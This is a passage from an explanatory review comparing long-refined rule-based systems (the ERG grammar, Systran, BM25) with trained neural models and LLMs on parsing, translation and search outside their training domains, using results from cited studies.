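| Essay on open-source software | 78.1 | 77.7 | 90.0 |
| Part of the Brown Corpus of American English | 79.8 | 78.1 | 89.9 |
| Transcribed spoken dialogues | 74.4 | 75.3 | 90.2 |
| Wikipedia | 80.3 | 80.6 | 90.6 |

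The ERG was more accurate than the trained parsers. It lost less than 2 points on every text, while they lost between 6 and 12. Its relative increase in error was also smaller, at 11 percent on Wikipedia compared with 46 percent for Bohnet and Nivre's parser.

The grammar's developers had used some of these texts while developing it, notably the essay and the dialogues, which could have made the ERG look more robust than it is. But they had hardly used the Brown Corpus sample, and the annotators did not see the Wikipedia text until the grammar and parser were frozen. The ERG lost only 1.0 point on Wikipedia, less than on any of the other three, so familiarity with the test texts can't explain the result.

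### How fair was the English comparison?

The trained parsers had to work with an unusual description of English. The ERG sorts words into about 1,000 types, compared with 45 parts of speech in the usual newspaper treebank, and it treats punctuation marks as parts of the neighbouring words. Ivanova and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ordinary word division and the 45 parts of speech:

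| Text | Bohnet and Nivre | ERG |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* (home) | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Essay on open-source software | 84.5 | 90.8 |
| Part of the Brown Corpus | 85.2 | 90.1 |
| Transcribed spoken dialogues | 82.8 | 91.6 |
| Wikipedia | 84.6 | 91.6 |

The ERG was 7 points ahead on Wikipedia, which is the most informative result in the study because the two parsers performed almost equally well on text from the familiar domain. The gap had been 10 points with the detailed word types, so the unusual description put the trained parser at a disadvantage but accounted for only a small part of the difference in robustness.

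A more serious problem is that about 15 percent of the newspaper sentences were missing from the data. For some of them the ERG's parser had found no analysis within its limits on time and memory. For the others, annotators had rejected every analysis it offered. Suppose the ERG gets every word wrong in these sentences, and that they are of average length. Its LAS on all newspaper text is then:

0.85 × 91.6 = 77.9

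Bohnet and Nivre's parser would beat that if it correctly linked more than about 27 percent of the words in the missing sentences, which it almost certainly would. Someone who can use only one parser and needs every sentence analyzed might therefore be better off with the trained one, at least on newspaper text.

Ivanova and colleagues point out that a user can run both the ERG and the trained parser, and fall back on the trained parser when the grammar has no analysis. This combination gives the same result as the trained parser alone on the missing 15 percent, and the ERG's 4.8-point lead on the rest raises the overall score by about 4 points (0.85 × 4.8).

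The reference answers may also favour the ERG, as they may have favoured Alpino, because annotators chose them from analyses the grammar proposed. But this bias exists in the home domain too, where the parsers scored within a point of each other once the word types were simpler. The bias therefore can't easily explain why the trained parser fell so far behind on other text.

The errors suggest that the ERG's dictionary helps explain its lead. On newspaper text, the ERG did particularly well with prepositions. Its dictionary records that "look" can go with "for", as in "look for peace", and that "history" can go with "of". A trained parser has to learn such pairs from examples, and a new subject brings new pairs. The slower, more accurate version of the ERG also got fewer than 20 percent of the links for conjunctions such as "and" wrong, compared with 35 to 41 percent for the trained parsers.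 All three had trouble with phrases that belong to a noun, such as "with olives" in "the pizza with olives", and most often attached them to the verb.

These two studies are the best evidence for the claim in parsing. In both, a grammar that people had refined for a decade or more kept its accuracy better than at least one newer trained parser. But the grammars were also hand-written, and the trained parsers had learned from less than a million words of annotated text, without the kind of pretraining BERT later used. Measuring what the years of refinement contributed would require testing an early version of the ERG on the same texts. If the 1995 grammar also lost less than 2 points outside its home domain, the robustness would come from writing rules by hand rather than from correcting them for 20 years.

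Better parsing may also matter less than these figures suggest. In her doctoral thesis, *Bilexical Dependencies as an Intermedium for Data-Driven and HPSG-Based Parsing*, Ivanova (2015) used the parsers' output in programs for other tasks, such as working out which part of a sentence a "not" applies to. Gains in parsing accuracy sometimes improved those programs, but not always.

### Old and new parsers without hand-written grammars

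Comparing old and new parsers on unfamiliar text can test whether age itself makes a parser robust. *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (Fried, Kitaev and Klein, 2019) compared two older statistical parsers, Berkeley and BLLIP, with two neural ones, In-Order and Chart, all trained only on the *Wall Street Journal*. These parsers divide a sentence into nested phrases, so the scores below are F1 for those phrases and can't be compared directly with LAS.

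| Parser | Newspaper (home) | Brown Corpus | Web text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley (statistical) | 90.1 | 84.6 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| BLLIP (statistical) | 91.5 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| In-Order (neural) | 91.5 | 85.6 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| Chart (neural) | 93.3 | 88.0 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| In-Order with BERT | 95.7 | 93.5 | 89.3 | 87.8 |

The clearest comparison is between BLLIP, which goes back to a parser published in 2000, and In-Order, which dates from 2017. Their home scores differ by only 0.01 points. On the other texts they stayed within a point of each other, with BLLIP slightly ahead on two and In-Order on one. In Chinese, In-Order and an older statistical parser, ZPar, also had similar home scores, and their errors rose by similar amounts on broadcasts, blogs and web forums.

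So when trained parsers had equal home accuracy, one that was 17 years older had no clear advantage. This makes it less likely that the ERG was robust merely because it was old. The study doesn't settle whether refinement helps a trained parser, since BLLIP's age is weak evidence of how many rounds of correction it had received.

Whether the more accurate parsers were also more robust depends on the measure. Fried and colleagues report the relative increase in error, and by that measure Chart did worst. Its errors rose by 164 percent on web text, while Berkeley's rose by 128 percent. They conclude that progress on newspaper text had to some extent reduced robustness. Measured in points, however, Chart's score fell slightly less than Berkeley's on all three texts (11.1 points compared with 12.7 on web text). Chart also scored highest on every text among the parsers without pretraining, despite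 its larger relative increase in error.

### What BERT added

Fried and colleagues then replaced both neural parsers' word representations with a pretrained BERT network. This removed 25 to 55 percent of the errors, depending on the parser and the text, but the share was usually no larger outside the home domain than inside it. For In-Order, errors fell by 50 percent on newspapers, 55 percent on the Brown Corpus, 49 percent on web text and 38 percent on biomedical text. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which may be why it helped least with biomedical articles.

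The researchers had expected pretraining to help most on unfamiliar text, but it did not. This may be because adjusting all of BERT's parameters on the newspaper treebank erased some of what it had learned about other kinds of text.

The same percentage reduction removes more errors where there are more to begin with. BERT cut In-Order's loss between newspapers and web text from 12.4 points to 6.4. With or without BERT, its errors were about two and a half times as frequent on web text as on newspapers. Halving the errors is still a large improvement for someone parsing web text, whether or not one calls it robustness.

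Simpler pretrained word vectors removed only 7 to 8 percent of the In-Order parser's errors in English, both in its training domain and in other domains. These vectors represent each word the same way everywhere, whereas BERT's representation of a word depends on the sentence. BERT's large gain came with both a new kind of model and pretraining on more varied text, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

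The BERT parser may come closer to the ERG's robustness than the trained parsers of 2013 did. Its score fell 2.2 points from newspaper text to the Brown Corpus, and the ERG's fell about 2 points on a sample from the same corpus. This comparison is rough because the scores measure different things and the samples differ. The BERT parser lost 6 to 8 points on web and biomedical text, but Ivanova and colleagues did not test the ERG on those.

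Another result favours building some knowledge of grammar into a neural parser. Chart labels each possible phrase largely independently of the others, while In-Order uses the structure it has already built. With BERT, the two scored almost the same on newspapers. But In-Order got more whole sentences exactly right on every test text, and outside newspapers it did better on phrases longer than about 30 to 40 words. This is much weaker built-in knowledge than a grammar, since In-Order had to learn from examples which structures are likely.

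### A neural parser learns the grammar's own analyses

Cao and colleagues compared the ERG with a neural parser trained to imitate its output. The neural parser learned from about 35,000 annotated newspaper sentences and used word vectors from the pretrained network ELMo. Both systems turned each sentence into a graph of its meaning, with nodes for concepts such as "drug" and "introduce" and labelled links for who does what to whom. Cao and colleagues scored each graph by how well its nodes and links overlapped with the reference graph.

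| System | Score on newspaper text |
|---|---|
| ERG, all sentences | 93.7 |
| ERG, only sentences it could parse | 94.6 |
| Neural parser with simple word vectors | 93.8 |
| Neural parser with ELMo | 95.1 |

Even without ELMo, the neural parser matched the grammar on all sentences. With ELMo, it was slightly better, including on the sentences that the ERG could parse. The data also omitted about 11 percent of the original sentences, which mostly disadvantaged the neural parser because it can return an analysis for any sentence. So by 2021 a trained parser had overtaken the grammar in its home domain, although its training graphs came from the grammar and would not have existed without years of work on the ERG.

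The overall scores come from newspaper text and don't measure robustness. But Cao and colleagues also tested individual constructions and found that the two systems made different errors. The figures below are percentages of correct answers from several test sets, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Construction | Example | ERG | Neural parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | "pilot union" | 81 | 90 |
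| Name of several words | "Donald Trump" | 83 | 91 |
| Verb with two objects | "Sally baked her sister a cake" | 87 | 93 |
| Verb that causes movement | "The audience laughed Bob off the stage" | 41 | 55 |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the lead Brooklyn has held" | 60 | 75 |
| Words with all their arguments | "Mike gave them to a new bureaucracy" | 87 | 85 |
| "It" with no meaning of its own | "It is suggested that the flight was canceled" | 91 | 74 |
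| First verb's link to a shared object | "Humboldt supported and worked with other scientists" | 43 | 32 |

The neural parser did better where nearby words largely determine the answer, as in names and compounds. The ERG did better at identifying all of a word's arguments and at some longer-distance links. It also handled the empty "it" well, because a few rules cover that construction completely, while the neural parser had to learn them from examples.

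Both the neural parser and the ERG did poorly on some constructions. In "Frank dug his way out of prison", "dug" takes an object and a destination that it doesn't normally have. This construction never occurred in the training sentences, and the neural parser got 4 percent of the test examples right. The ERG, after more than 20 years of development, got 7 percent, because its developers would have had to add a separate dictionary entry for every verb that people use in this way. Sentences like the one about Bob occurred 12 times in training. The neural parser did better on them than the ERG, but neither was reliable, and adding more of the same newspaper data improved the neural parser's results on such rare constructions very little.

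Ten of the constructions came from a set of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, which gives a limited test outside newspapers. Averaged over the 17 kinds of link in that set, the neural parser found 73 percent and the ERG 69 percent. On the sentences it could parse, the ERG also found 73 percent. The average is crude because it counts a rare kind of link as much as a common one. Still, it suggests that the ERG scored lower because of missing analyses rather than wrong ones, a gap that years of refinement had not closed. Cao and colleagues report that the ERG gives full analyses for 85 to 95 percent of sentences in newspapers, Wikipedia and biomedical articles.

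### Large language models as parsers

LLMs were trained on far more text than any of these parsers, but the first ones researchers tested produced poor grammatical trees. In *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave several LLMs five parsed sentences as examples and asked them to parse others in the same format. They compared the LLMs with a neural parser of the same design as Chart, trained on the full newspaper treebank. The unfamiliar texts were 1,000 sentences from dialogues, forums, legal texts, literature and reviews.

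| Parser | F1, newspaper text | F1, other domains | F1, other domains, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained neural parser | 95.8 | 87.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 74.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.6 | 56.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 47.9 | 44.3 | 51.7 |

GPT-4 and the trained parser both lost 8.4 points outside newspapers, so pretraining on vast amounts of text did not make GPT-4 more robust by that measure. Because GPT-4 already made many more errors on newspaper text, the same loss raised its errors by only 31 percent but tripled the trained parser's.

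The LLMs often changed the sentence, for example by adding a word, and produced trees with too few levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the treebank's rules about which phrases can contain which others. The trained parser had learned these rules from tens of thousands of sentences, while the LLMs had five examples. An LLM may understand a sentence and still divide it into phrases differently from a particular treebank.

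The researchers wrote a program that checks the LLM's tree against the treebank and flags any combination of phrases that never occurs there. It then shows the LLM similar combinations that do occur, with example sentences, and prompts it to correct the tree. This raised GPT-4's score by about 10 points on newspaper text and 9 points elsewhere, so the drop between domains stayed about the same. The corrections helped by giving the LLM knowledge that annotators had recorded, much as Alpino's tags helped MST and Malt.

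These models are old. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current LLMs are much better at following detailed instructions and handling long examples. The scores are therefore not a reliable estimate of how well LLMs can parse today.

Bannò, Karanasou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting the English Grammar Profile for L2 grammatical analysis with LLMs*, tested somewhat newer models on a narrower task, finding particular constructions in essays by people learning English. Learner English is a difficult domain for grammar software because it contains errors and unusual phrasing that are rare in edited text. A human expert marked 12 constructions in 3,671 pairs of sentences, each consisting of a learner's sentence and a corrected version. The researchers then compared their own hand-written rules with GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen 2.5. The average F1 for detecting that a learner had attempted a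 construction was:

| Constructions | Hand-written rules | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 73.7 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| Six defined by form | 83.5 | 73.6 | 86.4 |

The rules tended to do better when a construction could be identified from the form of the words, as with "enough" after an adjective ("good enough") or an irregular comparative such as "worse". The LLMs did much better when the answer depended on meaning. For example, to decide whether "would" refers to the future as seen from the past, a program has to work out when the events happened, which is hard to express as a rule about word forms.

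The rules typically failed on sentences like one learner's about how music can make people feel "better or badder". The rule for irregular comparatives matched "better" and counted the attempt as successful. GPT-4.1's confidence was lower for this sentence than for the corrected one, so it could detect that something was wrong. A developer could add a rule for "badder", but learners will produce other forms that nobody has listed.

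Bannò and colleagues only partly tested long refinement against massive data. They wrote their rules for the study, and the rules relied on a trained program that labels parts of speech. They also put the program's labels in the LLMs' prompts, because the LLMs had done worse without them. The scoring favored the LLMs, because the researchers used the confidence thresholds that gave the best trade-off between precision and recall on the test sentences. POLKE, a separate rule-based system that covers 659 constructions, could handle only the six defined by form. It averaged 78.1 on them, below the researchers' new rules, so the larger existing system was not the more robust one here. Its developers had validated it on text by native speakers.

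In a second experiment, the researchers used grammatical constructions to estimate how well a learner writes. They wrote deliberately broad rules to pick out possible constructions, then used Qwen to check which were really there. On the constructions that POLKE covers, this hybrid's estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of the learners' level, compared with 0.71 for POLKE alone and 0.63 for the broad rules alone. When POLKE selected the candidates for Qwen, the correlation was 0.75. POLKE's stricter rules passed on about 25 candidates per sentence instead of 60, and Qwen could not recover the constructions they had excluded.

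## Translation and search: older systems against trained ones

The trained parsers that lost to hand-written grammars had learned from less than a million words of annotated text. Translation and search offer far more training data, and in both fields researchers have compared one old system with several generations of trained ones. The old translation system is Systran, from a company that Peter Toma founded in 1968. It analyses a sentence with hand-written rules, looks up the words in a bilingual dictionary and builds a sentence in the other language. The old search system is BM25, a formula from 1994 that ranks documents by the query words they contain.

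### Systran on debates and editorials

Trained translation systems learn from documents paired with their human translations, known as parallel text. The statistical systems of the 2000s mostly collected pairs of short phrases from this text, estimated how likely one phrase was to translate the other, and assembled new sentences from these phrases. Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, was a popular source of parallel text.

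Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, reported on a contest in which 14 teams translated between English and French, German or Spanish. The organisers supplied about 15 million words of Europarl per language for training. They tested the systems on 2,000 other Europarl sentences and on 1,064 sentences from political and economic editorials, which they added too late for the teams to know about them. Systran entered its commercial system in four of the six directions without tuning it to Europarl.

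Volunteers, many of them from the competing teams, compared five translations of a sentence at a time and rated each from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept) and for fluency. The organisers also calculated BLEU, the usual automatic score:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the system's output that also occur in a human reference translation. BP penalizes output that is too short. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output.

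Suppose the reference translation is "She ate the pizza with a fork" and a system produces "She ate the pizza using a fork". The system's translation is correct, and it shares six of its seven words with the reference, along with four of its six two-word sequences, two of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. These matches give it a BLEU score of only 0.49, or 49 on the usual 100-point scale.

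The table shows where Systran ranked. A range means that the differences from some other systems were not statistically significant.

| Direction | Systems | Adequacy, Europarl | Adequacy, editorials | BLEU, Europarl | BLEU, editorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 10 | 9 | 1–8 | 10 | 9 |
| German to English | 10 | 3–9 | 1–4 | 10 | 7–9 |
| English to French | 7 | 2–7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
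| English to German | 7 | 5–6 | 1 | 7 | 1–6 |

Systran had the lowest BLEU score in every translation direction on Europarl, below even a statistical system that the judges considered much worse. Koehn and Monz suspected that BLEU is very sensitive to jargon. A system trained on Europarl learns the exact wording that the parliament's translators prefer, whereas Systran may use a synonym that people find just as good. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Systran still ranked ninth by BLEU on the French editorials, where the judges put it among the best systems.

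Systran rose in the rankings mainly because the other systems did worse on the editorials. The average BLEU of all systems fell from 26.6 on Europarl to 20.4 on the editorials, and average adequacy fell from 3.58 to 3.08. Systran's BLEU changed little, ranging from a loss of 2.0 points for French to English to a gain of 0.9 for English to German. Unfamiliar words were probably one cause of the other systems' losses. In the Europarl test, 0.7 percent of the German words were missing from the training text, compared with 3.4 percent in the editorials.

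A simpler explanation for Systran's steadiness than its decades of refinement is that nobody had fitted it to Europarl, so it had no advantage there to lose. A much cruder rule-based system would probably have been just as steady, only at a lower level. Refinement better explains the quality of Systran's translations, since it beat systems trained on 15 million words when they were tested outside their home domain. An entry from an early version of Systran could have tested this, but the contest had none.

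### Rule-based systems on the news

One commercial product might be an exception. Two years later, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008), in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, compared about 30 systems, including rule-based ones from several companies. They paid translators to produce a new test set from 90 recent news articles because they thought sentences held back from Europarl favored the statistical systems. Instead of rating adequacy and fluency, which had been slow and inconsistent, people ranked the translations from best to worst.

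The rule-based systems generally did better than the others on news and when translating into German. In a comparison of all translations of the news into English, the five rule-based systems that translated from German did at least as well as a competitor in 49 to 63 percent of judgements, against 47 percent for the best purely statistical system. The scores of the two kinds of system were much closer for French. German word order differs more from English than French word order does, and a system that joins short phrases has trouble moving a verb from the end of a sentence to the middle, which a grammar can do with one rule.

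These results make it less likely that Systran succeeded only because of its particular dictionaries. The systems all used hand-written rules, and their makers hadn't fitted any of them to Europarl. But they had also all been developed for years, so the contest can't distinguish between the three explanations.

### Systran's turn to data

Systran's developers supplemented long refinement with statistical training. *SYSTRAN Chinese-English and English-Chinese Hybrid Machine Translation Systems*, by Yang, Enoue and colleagues, describes the company's entry in a Chinese evaluation in 2009. Work on the Chinese-to-English system had begun in August 1994, and by 2009 it contained more than 1.2 million bilingual words, expressions and rules. The company had also added statistical post-editing, in which the rule-based system first translates the Chinese side of a parallel text. A statistical system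 then learns to turn these rough English translations into the human ones, much as it would learn to translate between two languages.

The hybrid came third by BLEU and first on two other automatic measures. Yang and colleagues report that post-editing improved the choice of meanings, prepositions and articles, but also introduced errors such as missing words, reversed meanings and expressions unrelated to the original. They give no score for the rule-based system on its own, so it is unclear how much the older rules contributed to the result.

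The entry also included a small test of data scale. Training the post-editor on 3.4 million sentence pairs instead of 2 million left its BLEU unchanged at 23.5. For translation into Chinese, the team added 13.6 million sentences of Chinese news to the text the system used to learn what good Chinese looks like. BLEU rose from 32.8 to 33.1 on news and did not change on scientific text. The team had expected no gain on scientific text because the added sentences were all news.

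Statistical post-editing was a temporary solution. By 2016 SYSTRAN was building neural systems without the rules. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016), by Josep Crego and colleagues, describes them.

### Neural translation out of domain

Neural translation systems read the whole source sentence into a network, which then produces the translation one word or word piece at a time. They soon overtook statistical systems in contests, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), by Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles, reported serious weaknesses in them.

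Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained neural and statistical systems to translate German into English on five kinds of text: laws, medical documents, software manuals, translations of the Koran and film subtitles. They then tested every system on all five. The two kinds of system did about equally well on the kind of text they were trained on. On other kinds, the neural systems were nearly always worse, sometimes by a wide margin. For example, when systems trained on medical documents were tested on legal text, the neural one scored 3.9 BLEU and the statistical one 10.2.

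The two kinds of system also failed in different ways. The statistical systems often left unknown German words in German, so a reader could see that something was wrong. The neural system trained on the Koran translated a subtitle meaning "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls," which is fluent English that a reader who knows no German would have no reason to doubt.

Koehn and Knowles also varied the amount of training data for English to Spanish:

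| Training text | Neural BLEU | Statistical BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million words | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million words | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million words | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The neural system was useless with little data, overtook the statistical one somewhere below 24 million words, and was clearly ahead with the full training set. Adding a model trained on a large amount of Spanish text raised the statistical system's final score to 30.4, still below the neural system's.

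The statistical method had been refined for more than a decade, which may explain why it was more robust. *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019), by Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang, tested that explanation. They argued that earlier researchers had used neural settings suited to large training sets. With a smaller vocabulary, stronger protection against overfitting and several newer techniques, their neural system slightly outperformed a statistical one on German to English with only about 100,000 words of training text. The languages and the kind of text were different, so the two crossover points aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the older method's advantage with little data apparently came from a lack of refinement in the newer one. However, Sennrich and Zhang tested on the same kind of text they trained on, so their result does not show that tuning also fixes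 failures on unfamiliar text.

### Translation in the LLM era

General-purpose LLMs now compete with dedicated translation systems. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), Tom Kocmi and colleagues had professional annotators mark errors in translations of deliberately difficult texts from several domains. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for most of the language pairs they judged. This is a big change from 2017, because Gemini was not trained for only one kind of text. Its training data cover so many domains that news, literature and speech are all fairly close to text it was trained on.

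Languages with little written text are a harder case. In *ChatGPT MT* (2023), Nathaniel Robinson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a dedicated neural system in 204 languages, and ChatGPT did worse in 84 percent of them. Newer models are considerably better, so that share is out of date, but the reason for the gap remains. Collecting more web text adds little data for a language like Aragonese if hardly anyone writes web pages in it.

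Rule-based translation has survived, particularly between closely related languages. Felipe Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2024) ran a contest for translation from Spanish into Aragonese, Aranese and Asturian. They used Apertium, a free rule-based system, as the baseline and concluded that it still performed competitively against the neural entries. Spanish and Asturian have similar grammar, so a dictionary and a modest set of rules can handle much of the translation. The rule-based system has an advantage here because it needs no parallel text, and it would have that advantage even without long refinement.

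One could also give an LLM hand-written knowledge. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, has a published grammar but almost no presence on the web. Seth Aycock and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2025), put the book into the prompts of LLMs and then removed parts of it. Nearly all the benefit came from the translated example sentences, which amount to a small parallel text, rather than from the explanations of grammar.

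### How BM25 ranks documents

BM25 adds up a score for each query word w that occurs in a document D:

score(D) = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avg))

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The collection has N documents, and n of them contain w. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words. The word occurs f times in D, which is |D| words long, while the average document has avg words. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repeating a word stops raising the score, and b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents. Common values are k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4.

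Suppose someone searches for "pizza fork" in 1,000 documents with an average length of 100 words. "Pizza" occurs in 100 of them and "fork" in 10, so their IDF values are 2.30 and 4.56. Document A, a note on table manners, has 100 words and contains each query word once. Document B, a restaurant review, has 300 words and contains "pizza" six times but not "fork".

For A, the fraction is 1 × 1.9 / (1 + 0.9) = 1 for both words, and the score is 2.30 + 4.56 = 6.86. For B, the length term is 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so the fraction is 6 × 1.9 / (6 + 0.9 × 1.8) = 1.50. Its score is 2.30 × 1.50 = 3.44, so A ranks first. If each repetition counted in full, B would score 6 × 2.30 = 13.8 and rank first, although it has nothing about forks.

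BM25 took about two decades to develop. Karen Spärck Jones proposed giving rarer words more weight in 1972, and in 1976 she and Stephen Robertson derived such weights from probability theory. Robertson's group at City University in London then tried several numbered versions in the TREC search competitions and presented BM25 ("BM" stands for "best match") in 1994. The formula is old, but it barely counts as "longer-tuned" in the strict sense, because its core has hardly changed in the 30 years since, whereas Google's engineers kept correcting their hand-made ranking formula.

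### Dense retrieval and BEIR

BM25 finds only documents that contain words from the query. If someone asks how to fix a flat tyre, it will miss a page titled "Repairing a punctured wheel". Dense retrieval tries to avoid this. A neural network turns the query into a vector q, and the same network or a similar one turns each document into a vector d. The search engine returns the documents with the largest product:

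q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₘdₘ

Training adjusts the network's parameters so that queries and their relevant documents get larger products than other pairs. Many retrievers were trained on MS MARCO, a collection of about 533,000 matching pairs, mostly short web questions and the passages that answer them.

On MS MARCO itself, the trained retrievers easily beat BM25. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they would also do so elsewhere, running ten search systems on 18 other datasets, including biomedical articles, finance, news, tweets, arguments and scientific claims. Only one of the systems, which generated its own training queries, was adapted to the new collections.

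They scored the results by nDCG@10, which looks at the first ten documents and gives more credit to relevant ones near the top:

DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the document in position i. A relevant document counts for 1 in first place and 0.5 in third. The table shows some of the scores, multiplied by 100. ANCE and TAS-B are dense retrievers trained on MS MARCO. In the last column, BM25 picks 100 documents and a trained network reorders them after processing each one together with the query.

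| Collection | BM25 | ANCE | TAS-B | BM25 and re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (home) | 22.8 | 38.8 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 46.5 | 30.6 | 38.3 | 52.3 |
| Covid research (TREC-COVID) | 65.6 | 65.4 | 48.1 | 75.7 |
| Arguments (Touché-2020) | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Financial questions (FiQA) | 23.6 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 78.9 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

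Averaged over the 18 new datasets, BM25 did better than six of the nine other systems. The two best dense retrievers with general training were 3 and 7 percent behind it, and another, DPR, was 48 percent behind. Results on MS MARCO did not reliably predict results on other datasets. Of the three systems that beat BM25, two used it as a component. The re-ranker was the best, 11 percent ahead of BM25 alone, but it took 450 milliseconds per query on a graphics processor, while BM25 took 20 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

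Some of the trained systems' failures reflect preferences they acquired in training. TAS-B's training method made it favor short texts, and on Touché-2020 the documents it returned had a median length of 14 words, although the average document in the collection has almost 300. Extra training for each new collection had mixed effects. Thakur and colleagues used a network to write queries for the documents and continued training TAS-B on them. TAS-B's score rose from 48.1 to 61.9 on TREC-COVID but fell from 46.3 to 35.8 on questions about Wikipedia.

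BM25's lead came partly from how the datasets were labelled. People can't judge every document in a large collection, so they judge only those that certain search systems find, and the test counts the rest as irrelevant. For many of the datasets, those systems matched words, as BM25 does. On TREC-COVID, annotators had never seen 14.4 percent of ANCE's top ten results, compared with 6.4 percent of BM25's. Thakur and colleagues judged the unseen results themselves, without knowing which system had found them. ANCE's score then rose from 65.4 to 73.5, while BM25's rose only from 65.6 to 66.8.

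BM25's performance dropped far less than that of the trained retrievers when the kind of text changed. This seems to be because BM25 recalculates its word weights and average document length from whatever collection it searches, rather than because of refinement. A drug name that occurs in only ten of a million documents gets a high weight without any training examples. Only the form of the equation and two settings carry over from older collections.

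There is a little direct evidence that fitting even BM25's settings to one collection can do harm. DeepCT, one of the ten systems, uses a trained network to weight words and then searches with BM25. Thakur and colleagues found that it worked better with BM25's default settings than with settings tuned on MS MARCO.

### Larger models overtake BM25

Newer dense retrievers start from an LLM with billions of parameters instead of a network like BERT. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, compared six of them with BM25 and two smaller retrievers. They used 13 of the BEIR datasets and two newer benchmarks. BRIGHT contains questions that take some reasoning to match with the right document, and BrowseComp-Plus has very long web pages. The average nDCG@10 scores for five of the systems were:

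| System | Parameters | BEIR | BRIGHT | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 42.0 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| Contriever | 110 million | 47.3 | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 50.3 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 64.9 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 48.3 | 37.9 | 16.5 |

All eight trained retrievers now beat BM25 on the BEIR average. Of the 13 datasets, BM25 kept first place only on Touché-2020, where it scored 44.4 against 35.7 for Qwen3. Part of the change may come from familiarity with BEIR, because developers have been able to use it since 2021 and several of its datasets include training examples. But Qwen3 also beat BM25 on the newer benchmarks, so familiarity can't explain all of it. The larger retrievers also have more parameters, more pretraining text and more varied retrieval training than those of 2021. As with scaling laws, we can't tell from this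 comparison how much each contributed.

BM25's score also depends on the software. With the same two settings, it scored 65.6 on TREC-COVID in the 2021 study and 52.9 in this one. Across the 13 datasets used in both studies, the difference averages about two points, far less than the new gap.

Fitting a model too closely to one kind of question still makes it fragile. ReasonEmbed, trained for difficult reasoning questions, was the best system on BRIGHT but scored only 48.5 at finding duplicate questions on Quora, where BM25 scored 76.9. Li and colleagues also estimated scores for different types of query, adjusting for the difficulty of each dataset. For how-to queries, ReasonEmbed's estimate was 0.2 and BM25's was 26.2.

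In a second set of tests, Li and colleagues changed the wording of queries. One spelling mistake lowered Contriever's score on MS MARCO by about 42 percent, but lowered the scores of three general-purpose LLM retrievers, including Qwen3, by only 6 to 12 percent. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered the scores of all the trained retrievers by 22 to 27 percent, so larger models helped much less with synonyms. BM25 was not included in these tests. It would probably do badly on both, since a misspelled word usually matches nothing and a synonym matches the wrong documents. The queries in MS MARCO average only six words, so losing one matters a lot.

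They also tested an attack in which someone with full access to a retriever's parameters wrote 50 nonsense documents designed to resemble many queries and added them to a collection of millions. For questions about Wikipedia, at least one of these documents reached the top 20 in 95 percent of searches with Contriever, 5 percent with Qwen3 and none with GTE, another LLM retriever. The attack uses a network's gradients, which show how a change in the text would alter its vector, so it can't be used on BM25, though BM25 is still vulnerable to pages filled with popular search words.

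### Tests that still favour matching words

Dense retrieval has a limit that more training data can't remove. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a retriever that represents every query and document by one vector of length 1 with d numbers. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query should return exactly that set, with each document in it scoring at least 2γ higher than any document outside it. They proved that the number of possible sets can't exceed a certain limit:

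n! / (k! × (n − k)!) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

This is because queries for two different sets of documents need vectors at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit in d dimensions. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, sets of ten require at least 52 dimensions, and sets of 1,000 require at least 3,296. The largest vectors in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and search engines for the whole web generally use fewer than 1,000.

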